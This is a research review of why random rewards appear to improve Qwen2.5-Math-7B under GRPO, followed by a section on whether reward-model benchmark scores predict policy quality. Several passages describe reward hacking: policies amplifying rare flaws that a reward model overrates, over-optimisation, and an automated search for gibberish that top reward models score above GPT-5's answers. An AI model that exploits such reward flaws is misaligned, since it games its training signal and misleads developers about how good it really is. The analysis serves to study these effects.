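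$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If half the answers receive 1 and half receive 0, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero. A constant reward therefore can't train a language model under GRPO, though it can train a simulated robot to balance. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the probability of a reward to zero, which left the model unchanged.

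If a model is often right, most of the answers that receive a random reward are correct, but so are most of the unrewarded answers, which GRPO makes less likely. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't explain why random rewards raise its score.

These effects cancel out on average. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let ∇ρ be the change to the network's weights that would increase this ratio fastest. Without any further rules, the average update is

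$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

The first step holds because the coin toss does not depend on the answer, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The second step holds because the advantages in each group add up to zero, so their average is zero.

Although the average is zero, each set of coin tosses favours some answers over others, so the model keeps changing, but in no consistent direction. Some runs should end with a better model and others with a worse one. This does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so reliably. It gained 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward, so nearly all the answers contribute nothing to GRPO's updates.

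### How clipping could favour familiar answers

GRPO also uses clipping, which stops the policy from changing too much at once. The model writes a large batch of answers and then goes through eight updates, each using a different part of the batch. By the later updates, the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so ρ has moved away from 1. With the usual setting, GRPO ignores an answer's effect on a token if that effect would push ρ further above 1.2 or further below 0.8.

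| Ratio ρ | Answers with positive advantage | Answers with negative advantage | Average effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Count | Ignored | More likely |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Count | Count | None |
| Above 1.2 | Ignored | Count | Less likely |

Clipping therefore breaks the cancellation outside the middle range. It pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but Shao and colleagues point out that the limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, clipping pushes it down once its probability passes 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. No token that starts above about 0.83 can reach its upper limit, so clipping can push such tokens up but never down. Over many updates, this could strengthen the model's existing habits.

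Whether stronger habits help depends on the habits. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% of its answers contained code. If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, this shift alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, an increase equal to nearly half of the actual gain.

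This also suggests why other models didn't benefit. The first OLMo 2 model and several Llama models wrote no code. A second OLMo 2 model, trained further on example answers, wrote code 98% of the time but was right more often when it didn't, so strengthening the habit would not help.

Shao and colleagues also tested the role of code directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. When they changed the format reward so that answers containing Python earned nothing, the model stopped improving. But the same change to the wrong-answer reward didn't reduce the gain on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. Avoiding repetition may also help, since a reward for not repeating the same text more than ten times raised the model's score.

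### Does clipping matter in practice?

To test the clipping explanation, Shao and colleagues trained the model on random rewards without clipping. They either removed the clipping rule or made only one update per batch, so that ρ stayed at 1. Scores did not improve on average, whereas runs with clipping improved consistently. Some runs with the rule removed still reached high scores, which fits random drift.

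Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found almost the reverse when they trained the same model with similar settings. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping was too weak to explain the gains.

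The calculation is less conclusive than the experiment. The ordinary part of the update averages zero under random rewards, so it pushes the model in varying directions. A much smaller push that always went in the same direction could have more effect after hundreds of updates. The conflicting runs show at least that the effect of clipping depends on details of the set-up, and that a few runs are not enough to measure it.

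Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's outputs less varied, as Shao and colleagues would predict, and that the outputs became more varied without it. Scores rose in some runs of both kinds, so becoming more predictable isn't enough to make a model better at maths. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, from past AIME contests, its score moved up and down with little overall improvement.

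### Has the model seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the test, MATH-500. The test was public before the model existed, and copies of its problems and solutions are easy to find online. If so, random rewards might make the model better at recalling memorised answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only the beginning, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different problem. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing 40% exactly.

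| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Its completion rate fell to zero on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which are newer than the model. These results are very strong evidence that its training data contained much of MATH-500.

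The completion test has to hide enough of each problem that the rest is hard to guess. When Wu and colleagues showed Llama the first 80% of each problem, it completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and 10% of AIME 2025, presumably because some endings are easy to guess. A low completion rate also doesn't prove that a benchmark is uncontaminated, because a model could have learned from a translated or reworded copy and be unable to reproduce the original wording.

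Contamination of the test doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gains, either. Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Because many answers were long decimals, they gave partial credit for getting close:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

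Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 when the correct answer is 100 earns about 0.75. The model improved steadily with this reward. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. With inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, performance collapsed.

This result fits the contamination explanation, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in kind as well as in novelty. They require long calculations and little choice of method, so a habit that helps with algebra or geometry may not help with them. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better comparison, and AIME 2025 comes closer to that. Random, wrong-answer and format rewards had raised the model's score on AIME 2024 by about 10 points, but Shao and colleagues found that rewards other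 than correct ones changed its score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the figures are imprecise, but the smaller gains on AIME 2025 are still hard to reconcile with a general improvement in reasoning.

However, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. It can't have been reciting only memorised answers, since those would now be wrong. When they retold the problems as different stories, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised methods for particular kinds of problem and relied on familiar wording to select them.

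*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the network and hypothesises that spurious rewards activate the model's capacity for memorisation, so that retrieving stored answers overrides general reasoning. Researchers could help check this by repeating the changed-number test after training with random rewards. If the model had switched to recalling answers, its score should rise on the original problems but not on the altered ones. If it had learned to use a good method more often, its score should rise on both.

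### Gains on other models

Chen and colleagues argue that the gains depend on the strength of the model, not on contamination or anything specific to Qwen. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, although training broke down soon afterwards. Its score also rose with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and weaker model, did not make similar gains.

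These results show that random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family. They don't rule out contamination as a cause, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and its teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The weaker Qwen model didn't improve, which suggests that contamination isn't enough by itself, but it could still contribute.

Their mathematical argument starts from the number of correct answers in a group. If n of the G answers are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total of n(G − n)/G above the group's average. Random rewards reduce this total, on average, by

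$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

But the expected loss equals the entire original total, so random rewards leave the correct answers with no advantage on average, as derived above. The loss is smaller for a strong model only because its original total was smaller. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 answers are correct, so the formula gives the same loss for a very weak model as for a very strong one. The argument may explain why scores fluctuate less when a model is nearly always right, but not why they go up.

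*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that something about the starting model matters. The researchers compared two checkpoints, or saved copies, of an OLMo 2 model from its original training. One came from the end of the main stage, and the other from soon after the start of a second stage that used more carefully chosen data. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, then tested them on newly generated maths problems.

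| Who wrote the answers | Checkpoint being trained | Score before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical training, so the number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. Memorised test questions can't explain it either, because the problems were new. However, the second stage's data included task-specific material, so the later checkpoint may have learned from similar problems.

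The best scores in the table come from selecting the luckiest of 16 runs, so the average gain of 4.5 points in the second row is a better guide to what a researcher should expect than the rise from 13.5% to 80.0%. Random drift would produce this large spread and modest average if some directions happen to unlock an ability the model already has.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still asked it to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a final line. When the whole prompt was random, its score never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, but it may have learned to follow the instructions more reliably, including the one about where to put the answer.

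### Starting scores that are too low

A gain also looks larger if researchers underestimate how well the model could do before training. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score with five different prompts:

| Prompt | Score on MATH-500 | Answers the checker could read |
|---|---|---|
| The model's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem" and the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From an evaluation paper | 61.6% | 93.1% |
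| From another RLVR project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Irrelevant Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Random rewards raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Adding a passage of meaningless Latin to the prompt raised it to 68.8% without any training. Shao and colleagues note that other irrelevant passages don't always help, so this result was partly luck. Still, the model scored above 60% with the two ordinary prompts, so its score with the default prompt greatly understates what it could already do. Models trained with the default prompt, the "Math Problem" prompt and the one from another RLVR project ended up with similar scores, so the size of the gain depended heavily on the score before training.

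The starting score may be low partly because the checker couldn't read 21.1% of the answers given with the default prompt. If those answers had been readable and right as often as the others, the score would have been 49.4 / 78.9, or about 62.6%. That is a gain of 13.2 points, close to the 13.8 points from the format reward. But the prompts that produced the most readable answers did not produce the highest scores, so readability can't explain all the differences in score.

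Wu and colleagues found a related problem with the chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen's base models learned from ordinary text without this template, and adding it sharply lowered their scores. They argue that much of the apparent gain from training was the model getting used to the template, since its score largely rose to what it would have been without one.

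Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise *Spurious Rewards* and similar work for this reason. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting the original model with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Chen and colleagues cite a similar objection from Oertell's team, who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and attributed the reported gains partly to how researchers had run the tests.

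Starting scores vary between papers too. Shao and colleagues report 41.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes another experiment in which the same model started at 4.8%. Raising the model's score to 70% would be a gain of 28 points from the first starting score and 65 from the second.

### Real noise in the labels

It would be a mistake to conclude that the quality of the rewards never matters. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checkers that make errors. If p is the chance that a checker rewards a wrong answer and q is the chance that it fails to reward a right one, the strength of the learning signal is

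$$J = 1 - p - q$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that reverses every verdict has a J of −1. A coin toss has p = q = 0.5, so J is 0. If rewards are given at random with probability 0.3, p is 0.3 and q is 0.7, so J is still 0. The theory that Gupta and Joshi describe predicts learning when J is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern on their newly generated arithmetic problems.

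The formula also explains why training can still work when the rewards contain a lot of random error. In one experiment in the survey, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. J was 0.2, so right answers still had an advantage. When the experimenters reversed the rewards for half the questions, the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

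Errors that depend on the content of an answer can do more harm, because the model can learn to exploit them. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Some labels that are meant to be wrong are also right. Zhu's team built a training set from a model's own wrong answers and found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had rejected an equivalent answer. Final scores fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and with entirely wrong labels the score on MATH-500 was 9 points lower. Shao and colleagues chose their wrong answers in a similar way, so some of those may have been right too. Even in their experiment, rewarding wrong answers led to a score 5 points lower than rewarding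 correct ones.

Under each of the rival explanations, random rewards add no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement has to come from something the model could already do, such as using a good method, recalling a solution or following instructions about format. Several of these probably contributed to the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The most direct evidence in that case is for contamination and a low starting score, while the role of clipping is still disputed.

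### Controls for new training methods

The most direct control is to train the same model with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as a diagnostic. If a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points, the gain is no larger than the one from random rewards. Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points in the original experiment, and a score of around 70% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points. Researchers should therefore run both the method and the control several times and compare the averages.

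Researchers also need to measure the starting score carefully. They can try several reasonable prompts, with and without the chat template, and choose one using questions that aren't in the test. They could also report how many answers the checker could read, which would show how much room there was to improve the format alone.

A third check is to use models from several families. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer and one that trains it on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. A useful method can still fail on another family if its settings were tuned for a different model. For example, Shao and colleagues reached only 54.8% with the single-problem method on Qwen2.5-7B, while the model released by its inventors scored 71.2%.

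Finally, the test should contain questions newer than the model. A contest like AIME is convenient, but 30 questions are too few to detect small gains, and each year's questions soon become training data for later models. Generated questions avoid both problems but usually test a narrower skill. Older tests can still be useful if the model can't complete their questions when given only the first part of each. MinervaMath passed that check for all three models in the table, so a random-reward run on it could help separate the effect of memorised questions from that of unfamiliar ones.

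## Does a high reward-model score predict a well-trained policy?

A reward model can rank answers well on a benchmark and still produce a poor policy. Pairwise accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, but training pushes the policy toward the answers that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model gives very high scores to a few bad answers, its average accuracy hardly changes, but the policy can learn to produce those answers. Conversely, training with random rewards can raise a language model's test score, even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are right.

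### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all answers without it, and the reward model makes no other mistakes. In a random pair of the policy's answers, the chance that exactly one has the flaw is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. The reward model misranks at most these pairs, so its accuracy is still about 98%.

Best-of-n sampling picks a flawed answer whenever the n answers include one. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256.

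Reinforcement learning can amplify much rarer flaws. The usual goal is a high average reward minus λ times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The policy that best meets this goal is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by e^(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 has the flaw, but those answers score 2 points higher than the rest, which all score about the same. With λ = 0.2, the probability of flawed answers rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others, so 69% of the best policy's answers have the flaw. The same flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. A real training run may stop before it reaches this policy, or may never produce a flawed answer and so never reinforce the flaw.

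In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) make the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best available one. Tien's team found the same problem in control tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, so it isn't limited to language models.

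In an extreme example, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find text that reward models overrate, and tested it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts had a mean score of +17.48. Two versions of the search produced gibberish with mean scores of +33.64 and +43.78. All 800 pieces from the higher-scoring version outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second reward model, built on Qwen3, gave GPT-5's answers a mean score of +8.12 and the two sets of gibberish +16.86 and +14.81.

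The first reward model gave random text a mean score of −3.42, so it does not reward nonsense in general. It overrates particular patterns that are unlikely to appear in a benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues designed their search to move away from ordinary language and used no penalty for drifting. Their result shows that a top-ranked reward model can have very large errors, but it does not show that ordinary training would find these particular errors.

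### Using one reward model to grade another

Researchers have to train policies to find out how much such errors matter. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as expensive and noisy, and notes that the result may depend on choices such as the algorithm and the amount of computation. Human approval is also usually both the training signal and the test, so the same mistakes can affect both.

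Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided the cost of human judges by treating one reward model as the true reward for another. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each one took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

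$$\text{share} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained on the imperfect copy of that reward, and π\* is the policy trained on the true reward. If the average true reward rises from 2 to 5 after training on the copy and from 2 to 6 after training on the true reward, the share is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75.

The rank correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench's pairs was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-n is easier to predict because it changes the policy less.

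The most informative test pairs also differed between the two methods. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-n when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when they compared excellent answers with middling ones. This makes sense if PPO moves the policy further, since the reward model then has to compare good answers with one another for more of the training run. A benchmark whose rejected answers are obviously bad barely tests those comparisons.

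Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if a reward model's errors were pure noise. They assumed that the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, with a normal distribution for each. If the true reward has standard deviation σᵣ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the real share of any rise in the learned score is d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²). They calculated its relationship to the accuracy a numerically, but it simplifies to

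$$d = \sin^2\big(180^\circ \times (a - 0.5)\big)$$

An accuracy of 60% gives a d of about 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. Under these assumptions, further optimisation raises the learned score more than it improves the policy, but it never makes the policy worse.

The experiments did not always follow this pattern. With one choice of true reward, drawing more answers for best-of-n caused almost no drop in quality. With another, quality fell noticeably for nearly all the imperfect copies, although some were about as accurate as those in the first case. When the true reward falls while the learned score keeps rising, this is called over-optimisation. The noise model leaves it out because its errors are normally distributed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, so a higher learned score still means a better answer on average, whereas in the earlier example the highest scores all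 go to flawed answers.

The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may also be too high. All ten reward models started from the same language model and were trained on the same answers, so they probably share some biases. If they all overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers counts as a success.

### Asking people to judge the trained models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They took nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and used each one to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and another picked at random became the rejected one. They then put the nine trained models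 on Chatbot Arena, along with three models without this training, and collected 12,190 votes.

Among the nine reward models, a higher RewardBench score tended to go with a worse policy. Four of the nine trained policies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the original Llama's 1178. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-scoring policy. The best policy scored 1216, 38 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between them.

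Frick and colleagues built their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from earlier Chatbot Arena votes and questions with checkable answers. They report a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the new votes, and found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. But with only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of metric and topic, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to be an overestimate. The negative result for RewardBench is uncertain for similar reasons, especially because all nine reward models scored well on it.

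DPO also makes over-optimisation less likely in this experiment. The reward models scored only answers that the original Llama had written, so the policy could not search for new answers that the reward models would overrate. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with PPO.

PPE includes a trivial baseline, a "naive verbosity" model that favours the longer answer. On pairs of correct and incorrect programs, it chose the correct program only 31% of the time. Picking the shorter program would therefore be right about 69% of the time, better than 14 of the 15 reward models and judges in the paper's main comparison. A reward model's score on that part of PPE may reflect its length bias as much as its ability to spot bugs.

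### Seventeen training runs with PPO

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 with their results in best-of-n sampling and full training. For best-of-n, they drew 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They used 113 reward models to select among these answers, and measured the results on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result was 0.87.

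They then trained the same language model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. In the table, the "matched" reward models are built from the Tulu family, like the policy, and were trained on the same kind of prompts that PPO used.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
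| Matched, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their values are not comparable with each other. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, but were among the worst for training a policy with PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

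Among the nine matched reward models, the benchmark score had no visible relationship to policy quality. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine. This resembles the D4RL results, where reward models of unequal quality led to similar policies. The correlation over all 17 runs, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.72, but it falls to about 0.21 without the worst reward model, so the score was clearly useful for identifying that model as bad but not much use for comparing the rest.

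The reward models trained on reversed preferences are useful as trivial baselines. One that scored 21.9, slightly below chance, left the policy at 54.2, so not every reward makes PPO raise the average. The six-point gain from the matched reward models must depend on something in their preference data. That could be something simple, such as a preference for a certain length or layout, and a PPO run that rewards only length would help test this.

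The results may also understate over-optimisation. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across a range of settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look like a success.

Other benchmarks also failed to predict how well the mismatched reward models would train a policy. The reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 scored 88.9 on the original RewardBench, higher than any of the matched reward models. On PPE's human preferences, it scored 63.2, while the reward model used to train the best policy scored 62.5. PPE's advantage in its designers' experiment therefore did not hold for PPO with a different policy.

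*R-Align* (2026) reports a more severe failure with newer models. It compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which judge answers by writing text instead of outputting a single number. The two had comparable scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. Each then provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings, and the measured reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on general questions, science, code and instruction following. A single comparison can't show how common this is, but it shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality.

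*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can account for individual preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. PPE and RewardBench 2 were also found to have encouraging correlations by their own designers. Correlations depend on the policy, the algorithm and the range of reward models, so a test by another team on a different policy would be more convincing.

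### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can be a poor teacher even if it ranks every pair correctly. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe the gaps with the reward variance:

$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

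Here y and y′ are two answers that the policy samples independently for the same prompt. Suppose a policy has three equally likely answers: bad, good and excellent. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks all three pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. Another reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.9. It wrongly ranks the good answer above the excellent one, but its variance is about 0.2, roughly 3,000 times as large.

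Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether the true reward or the learned one, is at least proportional to Var^(−1/3). Var is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. In the example, the minimum time for the first reward model is about 14 times that for the second. When the policy's answers all get nearly the same score, the scores provide little basis for favouring any of them. A constant reward is the extreme case, with zero variance.

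Researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the scores by 100 would raise the variance 10,000 times without adding information. Even on a common scale, a reward model can separate a benchmark's answers clearly but give nearly equal scores to the answers that a particular policy writes. The same reward model may separate another policy's answers well, so the best reward model for training depends on the policy.

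This theory could explain why the Llama-based reward models improved Tulu so little under PPO. But a mismatch between reward model and policy could also cause ordinary ranking errors on the policy's answers, so the theory is only one possible explanation.

In a second theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with one that gets almost every pair wrong. An inaccurate reward model can work well because accuracy counts every pair of possible answers equally. If there are 1,000 possible answers, a reward model could put the best one far above the rest and rank the other 999 in reverse order. Its accuracy would be only 0.2%, because it would be right only about the 999 pairs, out of 499,500, that include the best answer. A policy that maximises this reward would still learn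 to give the best answer.

That theorem assumes that the policy is simplified so that each answer has its own adjustable probability, and that training uses exact calculations instead of samples. It shows that such reward models exist, not that developers often build them. But Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a learned reward with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

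*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism, that ranking accuracy treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful. The effect of an error on training depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. Overrating a mediocre answer may do little damage if the policy goes on to learn better ones, but a lot if the policy settles on that answer.

### Do moderately accurate reward models teach best?

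Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained reward models for different lengths of time to judge whether long answers were relevant, factual and complete. Accuracy on factuality, for example, ranged from 64% to 77%. They then used the reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. In each case, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

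They suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. Reward variance may also have contributed, since the reward models that produced the best policies for relevance and completeness gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones. For factuality, though, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied scores.

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If ten reward models all train policies equally well, the most accurate one will produce the best policy only one time in ten, and most of the other nine will count as moderately accurate. The policy scores are also imperfect, because Chen and colleagues computed them with three separate reward models that were only about 70% to 78% accurate. The experiment used one dataset and small models. It is reasonable evidence that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy, but weak evidence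 that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

### Where benchmark scores remain informative

Benchmark scores are most useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling, at least when n is small. The correlation of 0.87 for RewardBench 2 is evidence of this. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores gave a larger improvement on maths and coding questions when they selected from several answers by Tulu 2 13B. The policy doesn't change in best-of-n sampling, so the answers the reward model scores are much like those in a benchmark. The opening example shows why relying on benchmark scores becomes less safe as n grows.

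How well a reward model's score predicts policy performance still depends on the questions and the policy. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on maths pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of pairs. Under PPO, the correlation between maths accuracy and maths results was only 0.15. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate answers partly because stronger models got too many questions right, which left the reward models little to choose between. Their correlation of 0.87 may therefore be higher than a developer with a stronger model would find.

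A benchmark can rule out bad reward models for reinforcement learning. In the PPO experiments, the three reward models that scored 42.0 or less produced worse policies than all nine matched reward models that scored 49.8 or more. The cut-off will differ for other benchmarks and policies.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest areas may also predict the quality of the trained policy better than its average accuracy does. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy and human votes peaked at 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's worst categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit its reward model wherever that model is weak. The 0.80 comes from the same nine models as the 0.77, so it is no more certain.

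Malik and colleagues recommend that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. That means training a new one on the same kind of preference data, but starting from a model in the policy's family and using prompts like those in the PPO run. Their results support matching the model family and prompts more strongly than they support choosing a high-scoring recipe, since all nine matched reward models led to almost the same policy score.

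## Can a learned reward be checked without training a policy?

In a simulated task, a researcher knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. This comparison doesn't require training a policy, so a bad reward can't pass just because the recordings already show the task done well or the algorithm stays close to them. For example, Hopper can learn to balance from a constant reward, but comparing that reward with Hopper's true reward would show that they are very different.

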